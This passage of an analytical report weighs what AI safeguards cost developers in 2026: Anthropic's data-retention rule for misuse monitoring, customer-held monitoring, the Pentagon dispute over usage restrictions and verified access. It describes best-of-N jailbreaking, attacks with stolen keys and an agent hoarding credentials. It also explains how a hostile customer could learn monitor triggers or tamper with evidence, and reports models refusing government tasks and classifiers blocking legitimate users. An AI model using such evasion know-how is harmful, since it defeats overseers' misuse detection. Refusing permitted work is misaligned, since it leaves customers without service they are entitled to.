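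This was still a slowdown by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz blames Fable 5's data-storage rules, customers' dislike of several Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer quarter. Mowshowitz does not list refusals, though they may be one reason some customers disliked the models.

A shortage of computing power could also have limited growth. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in June 2026, describes demand for AI computing as higher than supply. A developer without enough computing power may have to turn away sales.

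Total revenue is too coarse a measure to reveal the effect of refusals. If refusals had cost Anthropic 1% of its potential revenue in the third quarter, the loss would have been about $170 million. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 46.5% instead of 45%. Any of the other factors that affect revenue could easily obscure a difference that small.

Customer retention figures have a similar problem. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that Anthropic's net revenue retention was at least 140%. At 140%, customers who together spent $100 in one year would spend $140 in the next, counting those who left as spending nothing. The figure would still be 140% if customers responsible for 10% of revenue left and the rest spent 56% more. The estimate also dates from a week before Fable 5's launch, so it cannot show how customers reacted to that model's safeguards.

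Growth in an AI product's user base doesn't show that customers are staying. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all grew because the market was expanding. In such a market, a company can lose customers every month and replace them with people who have never used AI before.

Anthropic could get a much better answer from its own sales data. On August 7, it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier without changing the main model. It could compare how spending changed after that date among biology customers and among similar customers in other fields. If the biology customers' spending rose faster, the old classifier had probably been costing it sales. The September releases are less useful because they loosened safeguards and updated the models at the same time.

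### What Anthropic tells investors

About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to Nolan. Anthropic warns that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even more harm. It says the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be more than the insurance industry can cover. It also warns that customers may demand extra contractual protections because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Investors could therefore lose money if safeguards fail or if restrictions put customers off, but Anthropic does not say in these warnings which is likely to cost more.

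The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives Anthropic some legal freedom to accept lost sales for the sake of safety.

### Do business buyers pay for caution?

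Safeguards may also win customers. A bank that puts an AI assistant on its website has to deal with the consequences if the assistant helps a fraudster or gives a customer dangerous advice, so it may prefer a model that refuses too often to one that refuses too rarely. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook.

Anthropic's success with businesses is consistent with this argument. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, in which Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. But this shows only that caution did not prevent Anthropic from growing. In Awan and colleagues' own survey, Claude's users put the most weight on how well it suited their work and on the quality of its answers.

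Some evidence suggests that large customers accept monitoring for misuse if they can protect their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes working with more than 100 customers, in fields such as finance, health care and law, on a system that looks for misuse while keeping the data in storage the customer controls. An announcement by the seller cannot show whether these customers value the safeguards or put up with them to get a powerful model.

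Stratechery argues instead that safety helps Anthropic through the company's sense of mission, which attracts talented researchers, including many who left OpenAI, and gives employees a shared reason to support decisions that also happen to be good for business. Better researchers can build better models, so safety could increase sales even if no customer cared about it. Stratechery also argues that Fable 5's hidden limits confirmed some critics' fears about depending on Anthropic, because they showed the company was willing to alter its models silently to enforce its policies.

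A single buyer may want strict safeguards for one use and loose ones for another. For example, a bank may want its public assistant to refuse anything suspicious, while its security team needs to analyze malware. If a developer applies the same strict settings to both, it may win the contract for the assistant but lose the security team's business to a competitor.

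## What did storing customers' data for misuse monitoring cost Anthropic?

The storage rule almost certainly cost Anthropic some sales of its most capable models, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. From June 2026, businesses that wanted Claude Fable 5 had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and answers. This included customers that normally bought Claude under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. Some of them held off on using Fable. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic offered it to eligible customers without storage while it finished a system that keeps the data in customers' own cloud accounts.

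### Why a provider would want to store requests

A classifier that judges requests one at a time can miss an attack whose steps look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

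Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then triples the odds that the account that sent it belongs to an attacker.

| Requests of this kind from one account | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 84% |

In practice, suspicion should build more slowly, because a security engineer who asks one such question will probably ask others. But if a provider judges each request separately and then deletes it, suspicion can't build across requests, and only the first row applies.

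Attackers also send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and hundreds of nearly identical failures are easy to spot in a log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* includes this technique, called best-of-N jailbreaking, among its examples. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

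A thief with a stolen password or API key (the code that lets software use a customer's account) can use Claude to attack the customer's systems. Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another case, in which an AI agent used in attacks on roughly 50 organizations gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

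Before the new rule, Anthropic already kept its classifiers' results for ZDR customers, though not their prompts or answers. It could therefore count how often an account triggered a safeguard, but not reread requests that had seemed harmless at the time.

### The June rule

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. It also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which is available only to approved partners. Chatbot subscribers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected only organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

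Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements could keep them for older Claude models, but had to turn on storage wherever they wanted to use the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, this meant setting up a separate subscription.

Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion on customers' privacy. By default, none of its staff could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted all other conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the data stayed with the cloud provider.

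This was not enough for many regulated businesses. Anthropic later said they had told it that letting a new supplier hold their data could require them to notify all of their own customers and update their contracts. Many also operate under strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. A law firm could object to a stranger reading even one flagged conversation, however rarely that happened.

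Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, published the day after the launch, warned corporate buyers that safety monitoring had moved closer to "potential government visibility". Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, although it sells Fable 5 through its cloud service. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose AI benchmarks depend on keeping some test questions secret, also held back from using them.

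Some security teams supported the rule. An early copy, which lebovic posted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, Anthropic predicted that mandatory storage of customers' data would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to a passage quoted by Axios. The company still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. It listed the rule, along with its support for safety legislation, among the benefits of having Anthropic at the forefront of AI.

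### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI did not follow. On August 19, it previewed a rival design in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company agreed that some risks appear only across several interactions, but said it could look for them without storing customers' text where its staff could read it. It calls the system Private Safety Processing, and it works as follows:

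1. Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for patterns of misuse.
3. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity.
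4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant text.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. It offers the system to eligible businesses but not to ChatGPT subscribers, whose conversations never had zero data retention (ZDR) protection.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, news broke that Anthropic would let businesses keep the required 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reported that Anthropic had been developing this option for months with customers in highly regulated industries.

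Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Under this system, the customer stores the data used for misuse monitoring in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so nobody at Anthropic has to read a conversation.

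Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data. Storing text should cost very little. A billion tokens of English take up roughly 4 gigabytes, so if storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for 30 days costs about 8 cents. Processing the same tokens as input to Fable 5 costs $10,000 at its launch price of $10 per million. Fees for reading, writing and transferring data could add to the storage bill, and someone on the customer's security team has to deal with the alerts.

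The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

A public beta followed in late November. An alert now arrives as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers and can feed into the software a company's security team already uses. Customers can get the system directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, but support for Microsoft's service was still to come. Pogorelec reports that Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves for the versions of Claude they manage, so the data never leaves their clouds.

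According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic still stores prompts and answers by default for at least 30 days on all Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, but only for their own internal applications unless they have separate terms. Anthropic can change or withdraw this offer, for example in response to misuse.

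### What Anthropic lost

Several customers have indicated that the storage rule kept them from using Anthropic's best models for some work. One firm quoted in the September announcement said the new system let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously could not. A company that runs critical infrastructure said being able to keep data in its own account "settled it". Omar Santos, a senior engineer at the networking company Cisco, said that balancing data control with safety was critical to wider adoption at organizations like Cisco. Anthropic probably chose these customers because they liked the new system, so their comments cannot show how common the problem was.

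Overall sales figures are only weak evidence that the storage rules reduced Anthropic's sales. As the previous section mentioned, Mowshowitz listed the rules among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the risk report, also mentions a "relatively low adoption rate" for Fable 5, but the model's high price and broad classifiers could account for some of that.

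The loss also depends on what customers did instead. Suppose a bank would have spent $100,000 a month on Fable 5. If it spent $60,000 on an older Claude model with ZDR, Anthropic lost $40,000 a month. If it went to OpenAI, Anthropic lost the full $100,000 and perhaps future business. The older models remained available on the old terms, so many customers could wait without leaving.

A rough estimate needs three percentages: the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from ZDR customers, the share of those customers (by revenue) that held back from using Fable, and how much more they would have spent if Fable had been available with ZDR. The values below are illustrative.

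| ZDR customers' share of revenue | Share that held back | Extra spending they would have made | Loss as a share of revenue | Loss on $16.8 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.25% | $42 million |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% | $336 million |
| 40% | 75% | 30% | 9% | $1.5 billion |

These assumptions are all plausible, but the highest estimate is 36 times the lowest. The strict rule's short duration probably limited the actual loss. Anthropic enforced it on all ZDR customers for only 12 weeks, and the US export-control order took Fable 5 offline for part of that time. Large banks and hospitals can also take months to approve new software, so some would not have spent much on Fable that summer anyway.

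Anthropic also spent staff time discussing the new system with customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the 100 largest US companies by revenue) and all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These discussions probably cost far more than storing the text.

### How well can customer-held data reveal misuse?

Moving the data to the customer doesn't have to weaken automated detection, because the same software can scan the same text. The move has a larger effect on who investigates an alert.

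| Arrangement | Location of the text | Automated checks across requests | People who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | A few approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Yes | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Customer's infrastructure | Yes | Customer's staff |
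| Anthropic's interim ZDR | Not stored by Anthropic | No | Nobody at Anthropic |

When credentials are stolen, the customer may be better placed than Anthropic to investigate. Suppose an alert shows that an employee's account has been searching for weaknesses in the payroll system at 3 a.m. Anthropic cannot easily tell whether this is an attack or a scheduled security test. The customer's security team can call the employee and quickly dismiss false alarms.

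The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the attacker. A front company that used its account to build malware would receive the alerts about its own activity. It could ignore them or use them to learn which behavior triggers the monitoring. Because it controls the storage, it might also be able to tamper with the evidence, unless the system prevents it. Under the June rule, Anthropic's own reviewers could have read the flagged conversations.

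Anthropic and OpenAI can still act against such a customer. Anthropic's classifiers check each request as it arrives, and its enforcement systems still apply. OpenAI learns the type and severity of each alert, which may be enough to justify closing an account. But without the text, the companies have more difficulty telling an attacker from a company hired to test its clients' defenses.

OpenAI's current terms allow it to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read requests that classifiers have flagged. But the company has to notify the customer in writing first, so a malicious customer would know when to stop.

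Letting customers hold their own data may also make it harder to connect attacks across organizations. If criminals use keys stolen from five companies, each company might see only a few odd requests. A provider that holds all five logs can compare them, but if each company keeps its own, the provider has to rely on whatever signals its automated systems can share without revealing one customer's data to another.

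These weaknesses matter less if only well-known organizations qualify, because a criminal group would struggle to pose as a major bank, and customers who do not qualify remain under the 30-day rule. The greater danger for a bank is probably a stolen key or a dishonest employee, either of which its own security team has good reason to investigate.

The interim period is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic had called storage essential, but then offered eligible customers Fable without it for about 12 weeks before the replacement reached public beta. It had enforced the strict rule on them for just as long. Without storage, it could not compare a customer's requests over time, so it lost the kind of monitoring that had caught thieves using stolen keys. How much this mattered depends on how many customers accepted the offer.

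There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the gap. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Strong classifiers or the storage rule may have kept attackers away from Fable and Mythos, but attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The cases also suggest that the rule had a limit, because ZDR customers could still use the older models, which attackers were using, without having their data stored.

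### Did competition cause the change?

The timing suggests that competition was important. Anthropic defended its data retention requirement on August 14, OpenAI announced its alternative on August 19, and Anthropic offered interim zero data retention on September 1. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the change as a response to pressure from business customers. The Stack noted that the new policy closely resembled OpenAI's.

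But OpenAI's announcement cannot be why Anthropic began designing a new system, because thirteen days is too little time to agree on one with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions had already spent months working out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated systems could see, and when a person could look. Bank examiners also cared about these questions.

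Those duties would have existed even if Anthropic had no competitors. A bank that could not let Anthropic hold its data would have stayed on an older Claude model or done without AI for some tasks. Anthropic would still have lost revenue and had a reason to find another way to store the data. The design fits this explanation well because it moves the storage and human review that customers objected to but keeps the automated monitoring.

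Some customers had reasons other than regulation to object. Cognition and Factory, which make AI coding tools, welcomed the new system because it would protect their customers' code and other confidential data. They described this protection as a promise to their customers, and a company that has made such a promise may choose a supplier that makes it easier to keep. This makes competition a more important factor, since OpenAI was already offering zero data retention (ZDR).

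Competition explains the interim offer better than customers' legal duties do, because those duties had not changed between June and September. Anthropic could have kept the strict rule until its replacement was ready, but it gave up monitoring across requests for eligible customers soon after OpenAI promised to preserve zero data retention (ZDR). That promise made waiting more expensive for Anthropic, because customers who might have put up with an older Claude model could now sign with OpenAI.

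Even here, the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the same time and may simply have wanted regulated customers to be able to use it. Knowing when the company decided to offer interim ZDR would help. If it decided before August 19, OpenAI's announcement was not the cause, although Anthropic may still have worried that competitors would not follow.

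## What have usage restrictions cost in contracts and markets?

The largest known losses come from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Defense Department). Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year in military contracts because it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Its executives estimated that the government's wider response could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic had already given up a few hundred million dollars in 2025 by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

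### How a usage restriction differs from a classifier

A usage restriction is a contract term that rules out a purpose or a kind of customer. A customer that cannot accept one may never sign, in which case the developer loses the whole account and not just the blocked requests.

A usage restriction can lose a company a customer even if the forbidden use rarely comes up. At the height of the dispute, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to its knowledge, the two restrictions had not affected a single government mission, but it still lost the customer.

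### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a contract with the Department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

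Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from court records. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

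The company said it restricted use in fully autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable and could endanger soldiers and civilians. It also restricted use in mass domestic surveillance, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

The Department held that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If so, the surveillance restriction ruled out nothing that "any lawful use" would have allowed. But a limit written into the contract would still apply if the law changed or if government lawyers interpreted it differently.

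According to thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic was willing to continue under the existing contract, or to end it and help the Department move to another supplier. An ordinary cancellation would therefore have been possible.

### The government's response

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On February 27, Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company.

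Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. Two days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. In June, the Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). The Department also said it would no longer depend on one AI provider. Even if Anthropic won back the right to sell to the Department, it would have to compete for work it once had largely to itself.

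Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic at all. But Amodei (2026) argued that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts.

If a defense contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $1 million on work for the Department, Anthropic would lose $1 million a year under the narrow reading and $10 million under the broad one. A cautious contractor might drop Claude completely even if its lawyers favored the narrow reading, because losing its military contracts would cost far more than switching to another AI model.

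### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department. The contract allows the use of OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had rejected. However, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

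OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where the military could more easily build them into autonomous weapons. OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update, and says these let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It argues that this approach protects better than relying mainly on usage policies, which it says other developers have done in national security work.

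This approach let OpenAI keep the customer, but it leaves open what happens if the Department asks for something lawful that OpenAI's classifiers block. The Department could cite the contract, and OpenAI could cite its red lines. Anthropic's proposed exceptions would have settled at least some of those disagreements in advance.

OpenAI also faced a backlash for signing. Fortune (2026) reported that some ChatGPT users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted instructions for moving to Claude. Some accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of opportunism for signing after publicly supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI has not said how many subscribers it lost.

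### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

US District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She permanently barred the Trump administration from enforcing several measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. The ruling also blocked Trump's ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of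 Anthropic* (2026).

A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

The relevant law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or manipulate a product to disrupt its operation. The majority accepted that Claude posed such a risk, partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way, which left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

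This reasoning could affect even developers that never refuse a contract term. Any model with refusal training or classifiers, including OpenAI's, might decline a task at a bad moment. If a government buyer treated that possibility as a security risk, a developer could also lose a contract because of safeguards inside its model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless the September ruling is overturned, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

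### Anthropic's estimates of its losses

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes March 2026 court filings in which three executives described the expected damage. In the table, annual recurring revenue means a year's revenue from ongoing contracts.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Department contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, lost immediately |
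| All work for the Department in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Sales to defense contractors and others that depend on the Department | 50% to 100% of revenue from these customers |
| All public-sector business | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue, which could shrink or disappear |
| The whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, adjusted the company-wide figure for how likely each customer was to read the government's actions as broadly as possible. The estimate therefore depended heavily on guesses about how worried customers would be.

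Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave specific examples:

- A partner switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending an expected revenue pipeline of more than $100 million.
- Negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble.
- A customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, citing the dispute.

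These examples total about $300 million, but only about $105 million of that was clearly lost. Most of the $105 million was revenue Anthropic expected from future business, not money a customer had agreed to pay. More than 100 business customers had also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic had reason to emphasize its losses, because it was asking a court to stop the government's actions before they did permanent damage. Its later statements do not establish the amount. Defense News reported that by September the company was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business. But in its prospectus for investors, the company says only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

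Anthropic could have lost several billion dollars to the dispute and still grown rapidly. A loss of $3 billion over a year would average $750 million a quarter, or about 4.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The long-term cost could be larger. Insiders told Axios in March that a lasting blacklisting would cost tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years, though they were counting future sales that Anthropic might not have made anyway.

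### Restriction or retaliation?

The restrictions themselves caused only some of these losses. If the Department had simply canceled its contract and bought another model, Anthropic would have lost the Department's business but not an FDA project or a bank's contract.

| Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The Department's own contracts | Anthropic's restrictions |
| Contractors' use of Claude in work for the Department | The designation, on whose motive the courts disagree |
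| Contractors' other use of Claude | Hegseth's broader order, which Lin blocked |
| Sales to other federal agencies | Trump's ban, which Lin blocked |
| Sales to banks and other businesses | Customers' fear of being caught up in the dispute |

The loss in the first row, $150 million a year, is small for Anthropic. It comes to $37.5 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of the company's third-quarter revenue. That share understates the eventual loss, because annualized revenue from public-sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years.

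The contractors' lost business in the second row is also a cost of the restrictions if, as the appeals court held, the Department excluded Claude because it could not rely on a model with built-in limits. If Judge Lin is right, Anthropic's public criticism caused that loss, and a company that refused the same terms quietly might have avoided it.

Negotiations might also have ended differently. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on wording. The next day, he publicly denied that they were still negotiating. If the two sides were that close, much of the damage may have come from the personal and political conflict.

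A developer considering a similar restriction still has to allow for political retaliation. Suppose the restriction would certainly cost $150 million and had a 10% chance of provoking retaliation that cost another $3 billion. The expected loss would be $150 million + (0.10 × $3 billion), or $450 million, two-thirds of it from the possible retaliation. That risk could discourage other companies from adopting similar restrictions even if their lawyers expected to win in court.

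The June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a different cause, so its costs do not belong in this total.

### New users and goodwill

The dispute also brought Anthropic a lot of consumer attention. Claude rose from sixth to first in Apple's US App Store within a few days, overtaking ChatGPT on February 28. By early March, free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026).

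These figures overstate the effect of the dispute because they start in January, almost two months before the public break with the Department. The daily records for sign-ups that Anthropic reported in the last week of February are better evidence. But an app ranking reflects recent downloads rather than regular use, and ChatGPT still had more than 900 million weekly users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

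A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would need 625,000 additional subscribers for a full year to replace $150 million in military contracts, and 12.5 million to replace $3 billion. Consumer growth could plausibly have covered the direct cost of the restrictions, but probably not the multibillion-dollar losses that the executives feared. Some of the new revenue would also go toward the computing power those subscribers use.

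No comparable figures exist for recruitment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which suggests that its position appealed to some people it might want to hire. It is not known how many, if any, later joined Anthropic.

### The exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies is a simpler case, because Anthropic chose to end the sales and no government punished it for doing so. The company already refused to offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 5, 2025, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

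Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and worried that they would use Claude to train competing models. A classifier would be a poor way to address the first concern, because a harmless request from a subsidiary looks the same as one from any other customer.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the amount at several hundred million. Neither figure came with a published calculation or included savings on the computing power those customers would have used.

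The lost sales were substantial at the time. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year in August 2025, so $200 million to $300 million in annual sales would have been 4% to 6% of the total. If the excluded customers' spending had grown as fast as everyone else's, the same share of third-quarter 2026 revenue would have been roughly $670 million to $1 billion. This is an upper estimate, since some of these customers would probably have moved to cheaper Chinese models anyway.

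By these estimates, the exclusion cost Anthropic more than the military contracts did. It drew far less attention, partly because the excluded customers had little power to damage Anthropic's other sales.

### Sexual content

Some developers also decline to sell sexual content, even when it is legal and the customers are adults. Unlike a ban on weapons work, this restriction excludes one use of a product that the same customers may buy for other reasons. A subscriber who wants help with both spreadsheets and erotic fiction may keep paying for the spreadsheet help, but a company that sells only an erotic role-play app needs a different supplier.

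OpenAI planned to enter this market. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as part of a policy of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI missed that date and then postponed the feature to early 2026. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

OpenAI did not publish a forecast of the revenue it was giving up. For illustration, if one in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users took out a $20-a-month subscription because of the feature, OpenAI would earn about $216 million a year, or about $22 million if one in 10,000 did. These totals leave out revenue from existing subscribers who might stay longer.

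Offering sexual content has drawbacks too. A developer has to tell adults from children reliably. If 10 million ChatGPT users were under 18 and an age check wrongly classed 1% of them as adults, 100,000 minors could get access. The developer might also lose schools, advertisers or business customers that did not want to be associated with the product. For a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, declining this market may be more profitable, so the forgone subscriptions alone would overstate what the restriction costs.

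## Can verified access win back blocked customers?

Verified access has restored some blocked work, mostly for established security organizations. By September 2026, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for its security program. Biologists have waited longer for access. The published counts do not show how many participants would otherwise have switched to another provider.

### One model with several levels of safeguards

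Under verified access, a company loosens its safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The model can stay the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, its less restricted version. Most other customers would gain little from Mythos. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

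Vetting helps when attackers and defenders send identical requests, which a classifier cannot tell apart. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help exploiting the same software flaw, and one of them is an attacker. The company will answer a group only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its members are attackers, so it blocks all 1,000 people. It then introduces a check that 80% of legitimate users complete and pass, but that an attacker has a 1% chance of passing.

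| Group | Legitimate users | Expected attackers | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 999 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Verified | 799 | 0.01 | about 1 in 80,000 |
| Unverified | 200 | 0.99 | about 1 in 200 |

The company can now answer the verified users, which cuts the number of legitimate users it blocks from 999 to 200 without changing the threshold for anyone else. This works only if attackers rarely pass the check. If an attacker had a 20% chance of passing, about 1 in 4,000 verified users would be an attacker, which is too many by the company's own standard. Vetting also gives the company more reason to keep blocking unverified users, including the 200 legitimate ones, because attackers make up a larger share of this group than they did of all users before vetting.

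### Access for security teams

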